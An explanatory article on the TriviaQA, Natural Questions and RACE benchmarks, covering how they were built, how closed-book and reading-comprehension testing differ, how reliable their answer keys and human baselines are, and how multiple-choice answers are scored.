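# TriviaQA, Natural Questions and RACE: testing factual recall and reading comprehension in language models

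## How can a question test either memory or reading?

TriviaQA, Natural Questions and RACE are benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers and a rule for marking responses. Researchers use them to test language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. All three appeared between 2017 and 2019. TriviaQA contains quiz questions, Natural Questions contains queries that people typed into Google, and RACE contains passages from English exams for Chinese school pupils, with multiple-choice questions on each passage.

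TriviaQA, Natural Questions and RACE were all designed to test reading, so a system received a text with each question. Testers now usually leave out the text for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. A model given only the question has to answer from what it learned in training, which tests its memory. A score on either dataset is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what text, if any, came with the questions.

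### What a language model is

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the beginning of a sentence, it computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), describes a model that learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages.

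The program is a neural network, made of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, represented by a number. As *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, a training algorithm adjusts these numbers when the model makes mistakes, so that its later predictions improve. The numbers are the model's parameters, and GPT-2 had 1.5 billion of them. The first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, uses a very large collection of text. It produces a base model, which continues text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation.

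A language model picks up facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) uses the example of a sentence saying that President Franklin D. Roosevelt was born in January 1882. A model that hasn't learned this fact can guess that a year follows "January", but it has to spread its probability over many years. Adjusting the parameters to make "1882" more likely after those particular words in effect stores the date. The paper's own model, T5, learned by filling gaps in sentences rather than continuing them, but the effect is much the same. Roberts and colleagues point out that nothing in this process guarantees that a model will learn any given fact.

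### Two ways of taking a test

The obvious way to test a model is to have it write an answer. The tester feeds in the question, picks a token (a word or part of a word) from the model's predictions, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step, so it gives the same answer each time. Drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities can give a different answer on each run.

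When a question comes with fixed options, the tester can skip the writing and compare probabilities. One of the sample questions that Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *RACE*, print asks where the first postage stamp was made, and two of the options are "in England" and "in America". Suppose that, after the passage and the question, a model gives "in" a probability of 0.5, and after "in" gives "England" 0.4 and "America" 0.02. The first option then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the second 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. The tester works out the same figure for the other options and counts the highest as the model's answer. Because products of many small numbers become unmanageably tiny, the software adds logarithms instead:

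log P(option | prompt) = the sum, over the option's tokens, of log P(token | prompt and the option's earlier tokens)

Multiplying token probabilities tends to favor short options over long ones, whatever their merit, because every extra token multiplies in another number below one. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, describe two common corrections. One divides the logarithm of the option's probability by the number of characters in the option. The other subtracts the logarithm of the option's probability without the question, so that a phrase gets no credit merely for being common. Testers can also avoid the problem by printing the options in the prompt with letters and comparing only the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". The model then also has to connect its choice to a label, and Qian and colleagues found that small models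 give a clearer signal when the tester compares the full answer texts. Comparing letters becomes increasingly competitive with larger models.

These details can affect how models rank. When Qian and colleagues scored the same six Norwegian models under two set-ups that differed in this and several other choices, the rankings were largely reversed.

The choice of method depends partly on the model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training after pretraining, comparing probabilities is more common for models fresh from pretraining, which have not learned the question-and-answer format, while written answers are standard for models that have had further training. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of mathematics questions, had to use written answers for closed models because the companies that run them do not give outsiders the probabilities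 needed. TriviaQA and Natural Questions offer no options to compare, so even a model fresh from pretraining has to write its answers.

### One question put three ways

One example question in *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) is which acclaimed 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign, the Allied attempt to capture islands in the Aegean Sea during the Second World War. The answer is *The Guns of Navarone*.

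When the tester supplies a passage with the question, the question tests reading comprehension. For this question, Joshi and colleagues print a passage that recounts the campaign and states that it inspired a 1957 novel, *The Guns of Navarone*, and a successful 1961 film "of the same name". To get the answer from this text, a model has to match "inspired" with the question's "inspiration", pick the film over the novel, and work out that the film has the novel's title. A right answer is evidence that the model can do this kind of reading.

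A correct answer is not conclusive evidence that a model read the text, because it may have known the answer already. One TriviaQA question asks which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War. Joshi and colleagues mention a text that describes *The Guns of Navarone* as a 1961 war film and names its director, but does not connect it with the campaign. A system that produces the right title from that text has either matched "1961" and "war film" to the wording of the question or used something it learned earlier.

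One way to measure how much the passage contributes is to ask the same questions with and without it. *NanoKnow* (2026) did this with questions from Natural Questions and SQuAD, another reading test, using a family of small models whose pretraining text can be inspected. Every model was much more accurate when given a passage containing the answer. The relative gain was smaller on average for the larger models, which answered more questions unaided. Even with a passage, the models did better on questions whose answers had appeared in their pretraining text. Memory probably helps them on what looks like a pure reading task, although those questions may simply be easier.

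Training can separate memory from reading. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trained models on anonymised text so that they would learn as few facts as possible. These models answered almost no questions without a passage. When they had one, their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right than the confidence of ordinary models with the same amount of training.

A system can also search for its own text, as in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019). They cut the English Wikipedia into more than 13 million blocks of text, each with over 2,000 stretches of words that could be an answer. One component scores how relevant a block is to the question, another scores how well a stretch of words within the block answers it, and the system returns the words with the highest total. If it returns *The Guns of Navarone*,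 search and reading have probably both worked. If it returns something else, the test score alone does not show which of them failed.

A system can also succeed by accident. Lee and colleagues give the example of a question asking how many districts Alabama has, to which the answer is seven. A block of text about Alabama being one of seven states with a certain tax on food contains the right word, so a system that retrieves it gets full marks even though the evidence is irrelevant.

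Roberts and colleagues compare this setting to an open-book exam, and the term "open-book" is now common, though people use it loosely. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, applies it to runs in which the tester gives the model the relevant paragraph and the model does no searching. In its wider sense, the term covers any test with documents, whether the system finds them or receives them, and reading comprehension is the easiest case.

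Last, the tester can give the model only the question about the film. This is the closed-book setting, which Roberts and colleagues compare to an exam for which a student has to memorise the material. Unless it is a lucky guess, a right answer has to come from the model's parameters.

Quiz questions contain several clues, and a model may need only one, so a correct answer reveals less about what the model has stored than it seems to. A model that strongly associates *The Guns of Navarone* with 1961 and commandos could name the film without having stored anything about the Dodecanese. Joshi and colleagues make the same observation about another of their questions, which asks who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organised the settlement of Utah and founded Salt Lake City. The last clue is enough to identify Brigham Young.

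A wrong answer is even weaker evidence, since a model can store a fact and fail to produce it. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling models to think step by step improved their recall. Further training on TriviaQA, with a reward for each correct answer, improved recall on both TriviaQA and several other closed-book tests, which suggests that the models had got better at retrieving facts they had already stored. I would therefore treat a closed-book score as a rough lower bound on what a model has stored.

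### How two reading tests became memory tests

Each benchmark originally gave the system a text to read. Joshi and colleagues presented TriviaQA as a reading comprehension dataset and attached web pages and Wikipedia articles to its questions. In *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues gave a model a question "together with an entire Wikipedia page". The model has to find the paragraph or table that answers the question, then a short answer within it if there is one, or else indicate that the page has no answer.

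Trivia enthusiasts and Google users wrote the questions without seeing the attached pages, so the questions make sense alone. One question in Natural Questions is what colour John Wilkes Booth's hair was. The supplied page has the answer, "jet-black", but anyone can understand the question without the page.

In 2019, Lee and colleagues took the first step by discarding the documents attached to TriviaQA and Natural Questions and having their system search Wikipedia instead. They kept only the Natural Questions items with short answers of at most five tokens, because longer answers tended to be extracts from a page that no system could be expected to reproduce word for word. This left a list of questions and accepted answers, and whoever built a system could choose where its evidence came from.

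Roberts and colleagues then removed the search and used only the questions, writing that "we completely ignore the matching documents supplied for each question". Researchers had tried closed-book questions before, and Lee and colleagues' comparison of settings lists GPT-2 as a model tested without evidence. But much of the earlier work on stored knowledge had used artificial fill-in-the-blank sentences. Roberts and colleagues wanted to measure this knowledge on questions of practical use, and to see whether models with more parameters store more of it. They found that they do. Before testing T5, they trained it further, or fine-tuned it, on each benchmark's own questions and answers.

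The change also required a model that could write its own answer. Many earlier reading systems answered by marking where the answer began and ended in the supplied text, so they could not work without that text. T5 writes its answer word by word, so it can take the question with or without a document. Roberts and colleagues dropped two parts of the original task, picking out the right paragraph and recognising that a page contains no answer, because both require a page.

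RACE has no closed-book version because most of its questions make no sense without their passages. In the sample that Lai and colleagues print, a girl named Alice hands a letter back to the mailman, and pupils have to say why. The tempting option is that she has no money for the postage, which is what she tells him. The correct option is that she already knew what the letter said, which comes out only later, when she explains the secret signs on the envelope. A few RACE questions, including the one about the first postage stamp, would make sense without a passage.

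Scoring also differs between the benchmarks. TriviaQA and Natural Questions use exact match, which counts a written answer as right only if it equals an accepted answer, ignoring capitalization, articles, punctuation and extra spaces. RACE uses accuracy, the share of questions for which the model chooses the correct option. A model that writes random words will score practically zero on exact match, but random guessing on RACE gets about 25% because each question has four options, and Lai and colleagues measured 24.9%.

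## What do TriviaQA and Natural Questions contain?

TriviaQA pairs existing quiz questions and answers with documents collected afterwards, so its answers are fairly clean but its documents are unreliable. Natural Questions consists of Google searches whose answers annotators had to find in Wikipedia. Because the questions come from searches, they are ones people really wanted answered, but the annotators often disagreed about the answers.

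### Quiz questions with documents added later

Joshi and colleagues built TriviaQA from question-answer pairs on 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. They dropped questions of fewer than four tokens, which tended to be too simple or too vague. The main dataset has 95,956 pairs, and its questions average 14 words. It has only 40,478 different answers, so the same person or place is often the answer to several questions.

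The documents came from the web and Wikipedia. To find web pages, Joshi and colleagues submitted each question to the Bing search engine without its answer, so that the answer would not influence the results. They removed quiz sites from the top 50 results, along with any page that had "trivia", "question" or "answer" in its address, and downloaded the top ten remaining pages. For Wikipedia, they used a program to identify the people, places and things named in each question, and took the article on each one. This gave them 662,659 documents, averaging 2,895 words.

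There were too many documents to check by hand, so Joshi and colleagues kept a document only if the answer appeared in it. This is a form of distant supervision, in which a system learns from labels that a simple rule assigns, without a person checking each one. The rule is based on the assumption that a document containing the answer also shows why it is the answer. The text that describes *The Guns of Navarone* as a 1961 war film without linking it to the Dodecanese Campaign passes because it contains the answer. An annotator checked a sample and found that the documents supported an answer for 79.7% of the questions with Wikipedia articles and 75.4% of those with web pages.

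Closed-book tests don't use the documents, so bad evidence doesn't affect them. The filter still affects them slightly, because it removed questions as well as documents. Of the 110,495 question-answer pairs in the full collection, about 14,500 are missing from the main dataset, apparently because none of their documents contained the answer. The remaining questions have answers that appear in the expected wording on an easily found page, so they are probably slightly easier for a model trained on web text.

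Joshi and colleagues sorted the answers to 200 questions by type. Almost 93% were titles of Wikipedia articles, about 4% were numerical expressions such as "9 kilometres", and the remaining 3% were other phrases. Of the Wikipedia titles, 32% were people, 23% places and 5% organisations. The other 40% were mixed and included common nouns such as "soup" and "barber". The high share of titles helps with marking, because TriviaQA also accepts other names that Wikipedia lists for the same thing. It also means that TriviaQA mostly tests the ability to name things, as few questions ask for a quantity and hardly any ask for an explanation.

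### The versions of TriviaQA

TriviaQA has several versions, which differ in their documents and partly in their questions. Each version has up to three parts: training questions for fitting a system, development (or validation) questions for tuning it, and test questions for the final score.

| Version | Training questions | Development questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 76,496 | 9,951 | 9,509 |
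| Wikipedia | 61,888 | 7,993 | 7,701 |
| Web, verified | none | 322 | 733 |
| Wikipedia, verified | none | 297 | 584 |
| Unfiltered | 87,622 | 11,313 | 10,832 |

The web version treats each question-page pair as a separate item, because many web pages repeat the same fact. A question with six pages counts six times in the score. Wikipedia usually states a fact only once, so the Wikipedia version groups all the articles for a question, 1.8 on average, and counts the question once. The verified sets contain only questions that the annotator could answer correctly from the documents. They are too small for training, but they measure reading more cleanly.

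The unfiltered version keeps the questions that the document filter removed. Joshi and colleagues recommend it for systems that do their own searching. Lee and colleagues used it but discarded the documents. The answers to the official test questions are secret, so they tested on the 11,313 official development questions and tuned on 8,837 questions set aside from the training set. They call the development questions their "test" set, so anyone comparing two TriviaQA scores has to check which questions each score covers.

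The copy of TriviaQA on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and data, includes a "no-context" edition of each version, with the documents removed. One of these editions combines the web and Wikipedia lists, which gives 17,944 validation items (9,951 plus 7,993). Both lists draw on the same pool of questions, so without the documents, many items are exact repeats. This probably doesn't change a score much, but it gives double weight to questions that have a suitable Wikipedia article.

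Researchers still use these document-free editions. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) drew 500 random questions from a no-context validation set to check whether altering a model's mathematical abilities had damaged its factual recall. A sample of this size is large enough to detect serious damage but too small to rank two similar models, because chance alone can move a score by about four percentage points in either direction.

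### What the 80% human score measures

Joshi and colleagues report that their best system scored 40%, compared with 80% for humans. Nobody in the study answered from memory, so the human score doesn't measure how many TriviaQA questions a good quiz player would get right.

The 80% comes from the annotator who checked the documents for 986 questions with Wikipedia articles and 1,345 with web pages. The instructions were to answer only if the documents contained the minimum facts needed, and otherwise to abstain. The annotator's accuracy was 79.6% on Wikipedia and 75.3% on the web. Apart from rounding, Joshi and colleagues give the same figures for how often the documents contain the answer, so an abstention evidently counted as a miss.

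The missing 20% therefore reflects the limits of the documents more than those of the reader. Joshi and colleagues examined 100 of their best system's mistakes on Wikipedia questions and found that 19 of the questions had no adequate evidence in any of the articles. A person who could guess or use general knowledge might well have scored above 80%. A model that remembers the answers might also score above 80% without being a better reader than a human.

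The figure is not useful for closed-book testing. The annotator had the text and was told to answer only from it, so a model that gets 80% from memory has not matched the annotator.

### From a Google search to an answer

Kwiatkowski and colleagues started with queries of eight words or more that several people had typed into Google within a short period. They chose long queries because these tend to be more complex. They picked out the questions using a few grammatical patterns, such as "who" followed directly by a verb. The patterns matched "who owned most of the railroads in the 1800s", but also "american comedian on have i got news for you", which seeks an answer but isn't phrased as a question. They missed most questions that begin with "how to".

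Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran each remaining query through Google again and kept it only if the top five results included a Wikipedia page. An annotator then received the question and that page. There were about 50 annotators. Each item required up to three decisions and took an average of 80 seconds.

The annotator judged the question before seeing the page. A good question asks for a fact and can be answered with an entity or an explanation. A bad question is ambiguous or incomprehensible, rests on a clearly false assumption, or asks for an opinion. Annotators rejected 14% of the questions at this point.

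For a good question, the annotator looked for a long answer, meaning a single paragraph, table or list that contains everything needed to work out the answer. Annotators found a long answer in 49% of all cases. In 37%, they found none, either because the page didn't answer the question or because the information was scattered. Nearly three quarters of the long answers were paragraphs, and about a fifth were tables or table rows.

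The annotator then tried to pick out a short answer within the long one. This worked for 35% of all questions. Another 1%, such as whether a phone can make calls in airplane mode, had "yes" or "no" as the answer, and another 13% had only a long answer. For example, one person asked why Queen Elizabeth signs her name "Elizabeth R". The paragraph explains that the R stands for *Regina*, Latin for queen, but the annotator found no phrase in it that would do as a short answer.

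Only 36% of the questions in Natural Questions have a short or yes/no answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept the others because they regarded knowing when not to answer as part of the task. The published dataset has 307,373 training questions, each labeled by one annotator, and 7,830 development questions, each labeled by five annotators. Google also keeps a hidden test set of 7,842 questions, each labeled by five annotators.

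### How far the annotators agreed

The four researchers who wrote the annotators' instructions checked a sample of the results. They judged 139 long answers separately, met to settle their differences, and then did the same for short answers. They sorted the answers into "correct", "correct (but debatable)" and "wrong". An answer was debatable if it could satisfy one reasonable person while another could reasonably doubt it. For example, a passage describing Yuri Gagarin as the first human in outer space is a debatable answer to the question of who first saw Earth from space, because the passage doesn't establish that his spacecraft had a window.

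| | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 51% |
| Correct but debatable | 31% | 33% |
| Wrong | 10% | 16% |

Kwiatkowski and colleagues count debatable answers as acceptable, which gives a precision of 90% for long answers and 84% for short ones. This is defensible, since most of the debatable answers would be useful to someone using a search engine. But only about half of the short answers were correct beyond reasonable doubt, and a model has to reproduce the doubtful ones too to get full marks.

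The researchers also collected 25 independent annotations for each of 302 questions. The annotators disagreed most about where blood goes after it leaves the right ventricle of the heart, giving 11 distinct short answers, all correct. Fourteen people chose some part of the phrase "to the lungs". Six chose a more exact answer, such as the route through the pulmonary valve into the left and right main pulmonary arteries. The other five decided that the page had no adequate short answer. Most questions were less contentious, and the most popular short answers accounted for 64% of all short-answer annotations.

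With 25 annotations per question, Kwiatkowski and colleagues could also score people as if they were systems. They used five of the annotations as the answer key. If at least two of those five people had given an answer, the right response was any answer that one of the five had given. Otherwise the right response was "no answer". They then computed precision, the share of the given answers that were right, and recall, the share of the answerable questions that got a right answer. F1 combines the two:

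F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This F1 is a single score for a whole set of questions. Another F1, also common in question answering, gives an individual answer partial credit for overlapping words.

On short answers, a single annotator had a precision of 63.4% and a recall of 52.6%, for an F1 of 57.5. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also combined the other 20 annotations into a "super-annotator", which gives the most common answer, or no answer if too few of the 20 people found one. Its F1 was 75.7. Pooling helps because it removes individual quirks, such as one person's preference for anatomical detail. Kwiatkowski and colleagues treat 75.7 as a practical upper limit for a trained system and point out that a model can legitimately beat 57.5, since it can learn what annotators usually choose.

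Like the 80% for TriviaQA, these scores come from people who had the page in front of them. They measure how consistently people mark up a text. A person who knew every fact in Wikipedia would still lose points for answering "the pulmonary arteries" when the answer key listed "lungs".

### How Natural Questions became NQ-Open

Most closed-book tests use the NQ-Open version, which comes from the five-token filter that Lee and colleagues applied in 2019. Their version has 79,168 training questions, 8,757 development questions and 3,610 test questions.

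The 87,925 training and development questions in NQ-Open come from the original Natural Questions training set. The 3,610 test questions come from the original development set, because Google had not released the original test set. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for nq_open* lists 87,925 questions as "training" and 3,610 as "validation", so validation and test scores on NQ-Open usually refer to the same 3,610 questions.

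The card's sample item is a search for the names of South Africa's metropolitan municipalities. It has seven accepted answers, and a model gets full marks for giving any one of them, although the person searching presumably wanted the whole list. Cape Town is missing, probably because "City of Cape Town Metropolitan Municipality" is six words long and the filter removes answers longer than five words.

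The filter kept about 29% of the original training questions but 46% of the development questions. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, explain why. A question gets into NQ-Open if at least one annotator found a short answer. Training questions had one annotator and so one chance, while the questions that became the test set had five. Suppose that half of all annotators would find a short answer to some awkward question. As a training question it has a 50% chance of getting in. As a test question its chance is

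1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97, or 97%.

The test set therefore contains more questions on which annotators disagreed. For about a third of them, most of the five annotators found no short answer.

Five annotators also supply more accepted answers, which makes the test more lenient. Test questions have an average of 1.8 different accepted answers, compared with 1.2 for development questions. When Min and colleagues accepted only the first listed answer, all four systems they scored did 5 to 8 points worse on the test set than on the development set. Under the normal rule, which accepts any listed answer, each system's two scores were within two points of each other, because the more lenient marking almost completely offset the harder questions.

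Two annotators' answers to an NQ-Open test question match only 49.2% of the time, and much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the questions. Min and colleagues asked trained workers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to about 14,000 NQ-Open questions, and the workers found several answers for more than half of the development and test questions. For example, a question about when the first *Harry Potter* film came out could refer to its London premiere on 4 November 2001 or its general release on 16 November. A question about Clay Matthews's career sacks in American football could refer to either of two players of that name. People who type such questions don't notice the ambiguity, which often becomes apparent only after some reading.

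Some of the accepted answers are wrong. For 29.4% of the development questions, the workers' list did not include the NQ-Open answer. Min and colleagues examined 50 of these cases and attributed 22% of them to an incorrect NQ-Open answer. If the sample is typical, roughly one development question in fifteen has a wrong answer in the key. One such question asks who was first inducted into the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The key gives John Fitch, who was the earliest-born inductee but entered in 2006. Thomas Edison entered in 1973, so a model that correctly answers Edison is marked wrong.

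### How well do people do from memory?

The closest thing to a test of human recall on these questions was a side event at a competition. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) describes the contest, in which entrants built question-answering systems that took up as little storage as possible. It used new questions that Google had collected in the same way as Natural Questions. For the side event, the organisers invited trivia enthusiasts to play against the systems and selected five teams of up to eight people.

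Each question had up to three rounds. In the first, one player competed against a system of at most 500 megabytes and had to signal as soon as they knew the answer. If neither side was right, the human team faced a system of up to 6 gigabytes and could discuss the question for thirty seconds. In the last round, the team also saw snippets from a web search, and the opposing system could be any size. Earlier answers earned more points.

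In the preliminary games the teams faced the organisers' baseline systems, and only two of the five teams beat them. The best team, which included several professors and trivia champions, won by 0.4 points per question, and the weakest lost by 0.6. These results are modest, given that the first-round opponent was a closed-book version of T5 with 60 million parameters, which had answered 17.6% of the competition's test questions correctly. But the baselines in later rounds searched Wikipedia, so the total scores do not compare the teams' recall with the models' recall alone.

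The best team then played a final of fifty questions against the winning systems. The humans did clearly better in the first round, where they answered by instant recall, and the computers did slightly better in the second. Only four questions reached the third round. The humans answered one of them correctly, about the second-largest city in Ethiopia, by working through the Ethiopian cities they could name.

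None of this gives a percentage that can be compared with a model's NQ-Open score. The organisers had left out questions that were too ambiguous or whose answers depend on the date, and many of the questions about sport and popular culture that people ask Google. A human judge also accepted sensible answers that were not in the key. The same players would surely have done worse on the full set with strict matching.

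A proper human score would also be hard to interpret, because people and models find different questions difficult. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) presents a newer set of quiz questions with difficulty ratings and includes a small comparison with human players. People's accuracy fell gradually as the questions got harder. On topics where the models were weak, their accuracy was about equally low on easy and hard questions.

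### Two questions about actors

TriviaQA and Natural Questions both include questions about actors, but these can test rather different kinds of recall. Joshi and colleagues give a TriviaQA example that asks who starred in and directed the 1993 film *A Bronx Tale* (Robert De Niro). One example in Natural Questions is "who played will on as the world turns", about an American soap opera, and the Wikipedia page names Jesse Soffer.

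Like the question about Brigham Young, the quiz question can be answered from more than one stored fact: either that De Niro directed the film or that he acted in it. A model that has stored neither could still reasonably guess De Niro as a famous actor who was also directing in 1993. The soap opera question depends on a single link between a character, known only by his first name, and the actor who played him from 2004 to 2008. A model that lacks this link has few other clues to the answer.

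The difference comes from who wrote the questions and why. Quiz writers know the answer and want a question that has only one answer and that players have some chance of getting. In a sample of 200 questions examined by Joshi and colleagues, 73.5% describe fairly precisely what kind of thing the answer is, as in "which fragrant essential oil", and 34% mention a time. Lee and colleagues point out that such hints would not occur in a natural question, because people who search for something don't know the answer. They type just enough for Google to find the right page. They also tend to ask about details that few people would bother to memorise, like the number of episodes in the second season of *Breaking Bad* or Demi Lovato's age when she made *Camp Rock*.

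Lee and colleagues' experiments give some evidence that the wording of the questions matters. They compared their system, which learns how to search, with an older method that mainly looks for passages sharing words with the question. The older method did slightly better on TriviaQA (47.1% against 45.0%) but much worse on Natural Questions (26.5% against 33.3%). Quiz questions evidently contain enough distinctive words to identify the right passage, while search queries often don't. Closed-book models have no passages to find, but the same distinctive words probably help them retrieve a fact from their parameters.

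Search queries also go out of date faster than quiz questions. The answer to a quiz question that names its year doesn't change, but Natural Questions includes queries such as "when does season 15 of ncis come out" and "who won the election for mayor of cleveland", which people typed in 2017 or 2018. The accepted answers date from then, so a model can be marked wrong for giving the current answer.

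There are plenty of exceptions. One TriviaQA question that Lee and colleagues reproduce asks what L. Frank Baum, the author of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, called his home in Hollywood. The name is as obscure as anything people ask Google, but the answer is "Ozcot", and the book title in the question gives away the "Oz".

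## What does RACE measure, and how is it scored?

Of the three benchmarks, only RACE still serves mainly as a reading test. Testers score it by counting correct choices, but they have several ways to determine which option a model picked, and the method they use can change the score a lot. Some of the questions are flawed, and models can guess a fair number of answers without the passage.

### From exam websites to a dataset

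Lai and colleagues collected RACE from English exams on three free Chinese websites. The exams were for pupils aged 12 to 18, and teachers wrote the questions. The raw collection had 137,918 passages and 519,878 questions. Filtering left 27,933 passages and 97,687 questions, about a fifth of each.

The filters removed questions that didn't have exactly four options, material with images or tables, and duplicate passages. They also removed questions containing the word "underlined" or "paragraph", because the plain text had lost the underlining and paragraph breaks. One website stored its answers as images, so Lai and colleagues ran two character-recognition programs on them and discarded every answer that the programs read differently. *EMBRACE* (Zyrianova, Kalpakchi and Boye, 2023), a study of the quality of RACE, mentions later researchers who still found duplicates and questions about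 underlined words.

RACE-M comes from middle-school exams and RACE-H from high-school exams.

| | RACE-M | RACE-H |
|---|---|---|
| Age of pupils | 12–15 | 15–18 |
| Passages | 7,139 | 20,794 |
| Questions | 28,293 | 69,394 |
| Questions in the test set | 1,436 | 3,498 |
| Average passage length (words) | 231 | 353 |
| Average option length (words) | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Vocabulary (different words) | 32,811 | 125,120 |

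About 71% of the test questions are in RACE-H, so an overall RACE score mostly reflects the high-school part. The passages include news, stories, advertisements and biographies. They use simpler English than newspapers or Wikipedia because the pupils were learning it as a foreign language.

In many earlier reading tests, the answer was a word or phrase from the passage, so a program could often find it by matching words. The teachers who wrote the RACE options weren't limited to words from the passage, so they could also ask about things it doesn't state directly, such as the writer's attitude or the best title.

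### Two questions about the Penny Black

The sample passage that Lai and colleagues print tells how the first postage stamp came about. Alice Brown lives in an English village at a time when the person receiving a letter has to pay for it. She hands a letter back, and a gentleman pays the postage for her. She then tells him that the letter is from her fiancé, Tom, who has gone to London to look for work and said he would put signs on the envelope. A cross means that he is well and a circle means that he has found work, so she doesn't need to open it. The gentleman, Sir Rowland Hill, later proposes a cheap stamp paid for by the sender. The government agrees, and the Penny Black appears in 1840.

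One question asks pupils to complete the sentence "The first postage stamp was made". The options are "in England", "in America", "by Alice" and "in 1910". The passage doesn't state where the stamp was made, so a reader has to connect the English village at the beginning with the government that accepts Hill's plan at the end. The date 1840 rules out "in 1910", and nothing in the story supports America or Alice. But someone who has heard of the Penny Black can answer without reading the passage.

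Another question asks what Alice's words show. The keyed answer is that Tom had told her what the signs meant before he left, and a tempting alternative is that she was clever and could guess their meaning. General knowledge doesn't help, because Alice and Tom exist only in this story. In the passage, Tom tells her he will put signs on the envelope, but there is no mention of him explaining them, so the reader has to infer that he did. A very strict reader could object that she might have guessed, but the keyed answer is still the more natural reading.

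### What kinds of reading the questions need

To find out how much inference RACE requires, Lai and colleagues had crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) answer and classify 500 questions on 100 passages. Two people labeled each question.

| Type of question | RACE-M | RACE-H | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching: the question matches words in the passage | 29.4% | 11.3% | 15.8% |
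| Paraphrase: one sentence gives the answer in other words | 14.8% | 20.6% | 19.2% |
| Inference from one sentence | 31.3% | 34.1% | 33.4% |
| Inference from several sentences | 22.6% | 26.9% | 25.8% |
| Ambiguous, or not enough information | 1.8% | 7.1% | 5.8% |

The two kinds of inference together account for 59.2% of the RACE questions, compared with 20.5% for SQuAD, a reading test built from Wikipedia. Word matching was enough for about 40% of SQuAD's questions.

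The labels are rough, since the crowdworkers who assigned them got about a quarter of the answers wrong. But a more careful analysis suggests that they understate the amount of inference, at least for RACE-H. The main annotator for Zyrianova and colleagues, who had taught English as a foreign language, rated 1,181 RACE-H test questions that had no serious flaws. Fewer than 100 of them (under 9%) needed only literal or synonymous matches between the passage, the question and the answer. The crowdworkers put 32% of RACE-H questions in the similar, though not identical, categories of word matching and paraphrase.

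Lai and colleagues also describe several kinds of inference question. Some depend on a detail or on the whole story, while others involve choosing the best summary or title, or identifying someone's attitude. A few need outside knowledge, usually simple arithmetic. In one example, a park is open from 8 am to 5 pm, and the reader must work out how many hours a day that is.

Not all of these require close reading. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), a study of how to judge explanations, took 1,000 questions from RACE but left out the summary and outside-knowledge types, on the grounds that pupils can answer them without reading the whole passage carefully. The published dataset doesn't label questions by type, so the researchers had to pick suitable questions by hand. Without these labels, a RACE score can't show whether a model is good at inference or merely at finding the main topic.

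### The two human figures

Lai and colleagues give two figures for human performance, 73.3% and 94.5%. Only the lower one comes from people taking the test.

The crowdworkers who classified the 500 questions also answered them. They got 85.1% right on RACE-M and 69.4% on RACE-H, which Lai and colleagues combine into 73.3%. The workers earned $0.70 for each middle-school passage and $1.00 for each high-school one, with five questions per passage to answer and classify. Lai and colleagues concede that they could not make sure everyone read carefully, especially the long high-school passages, so a model that scores above 73.3% has not necessarily outperformed careful readers.

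The 94.5% "ceiling" is the share of questions that Lai and colleagues found to be valid, meaning that they were unambiguous and had a correct answer. They assume that a perfect reader would get all of these right. No person or group achieved this score, and Lai and colleagues don't report how well the Chinese pupils did.

It isn't a strict maximum either, because the invalid questions still have an entry in the answer key. A perfect reader who guessed at random on them would expect to score

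94.5% + 5.5% × 0.25 ≈ 95.9%.

A model trained on RACE could go higher still by learning which option teachers tend to prefer in doubtful cases.

Lai and colleagues also use the 94.5% to argue that RACE is cleaner than other reading tests, whose ceilings they put at 82% to 84%. The comparison doesn't show this, because those ceilings are scores that people achieved, and the comparable figure for RACE is 73.3%.

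### Comparing the text of each option

Picking the option whose text has the highest probability favors short and common phrases. OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters released in 2020, took RACE with a correction for common phrases:

1. Give the model the passage and the question, followed by "A:".
2. Compute the probability that the model continues with each option.
3. Compute the probability of the same option after "Answer:" or "A:" alone, without the passage or the question.
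4. Divide the first probability by the second, and choose the option with the highest result.

score(option) = P(option | passage and question) / P(option | "Answer:")

One of OpenAI's sample prompts contains a RACE-M story about a teacher, Mrs. Smith, who makes her pupils write the names of people they hate on potatoes and carry them around until they rot. The question is what she asked them to write. With made-up probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

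| Option | With passage and question | After "Answer:" alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| names | 0.06 | 0.0002 | 300 |
| numbers | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 20 |
| time | 0.08 | 0.002 | 40 |
| places | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 50 |

Scored by probability alone, the model would choose "time", a common word. Adding the passage and question makes "time" 40 times more likely but "names" 300 times more likely, so dividing each word's probability with that text by its probability without it gives the right answer, "names".

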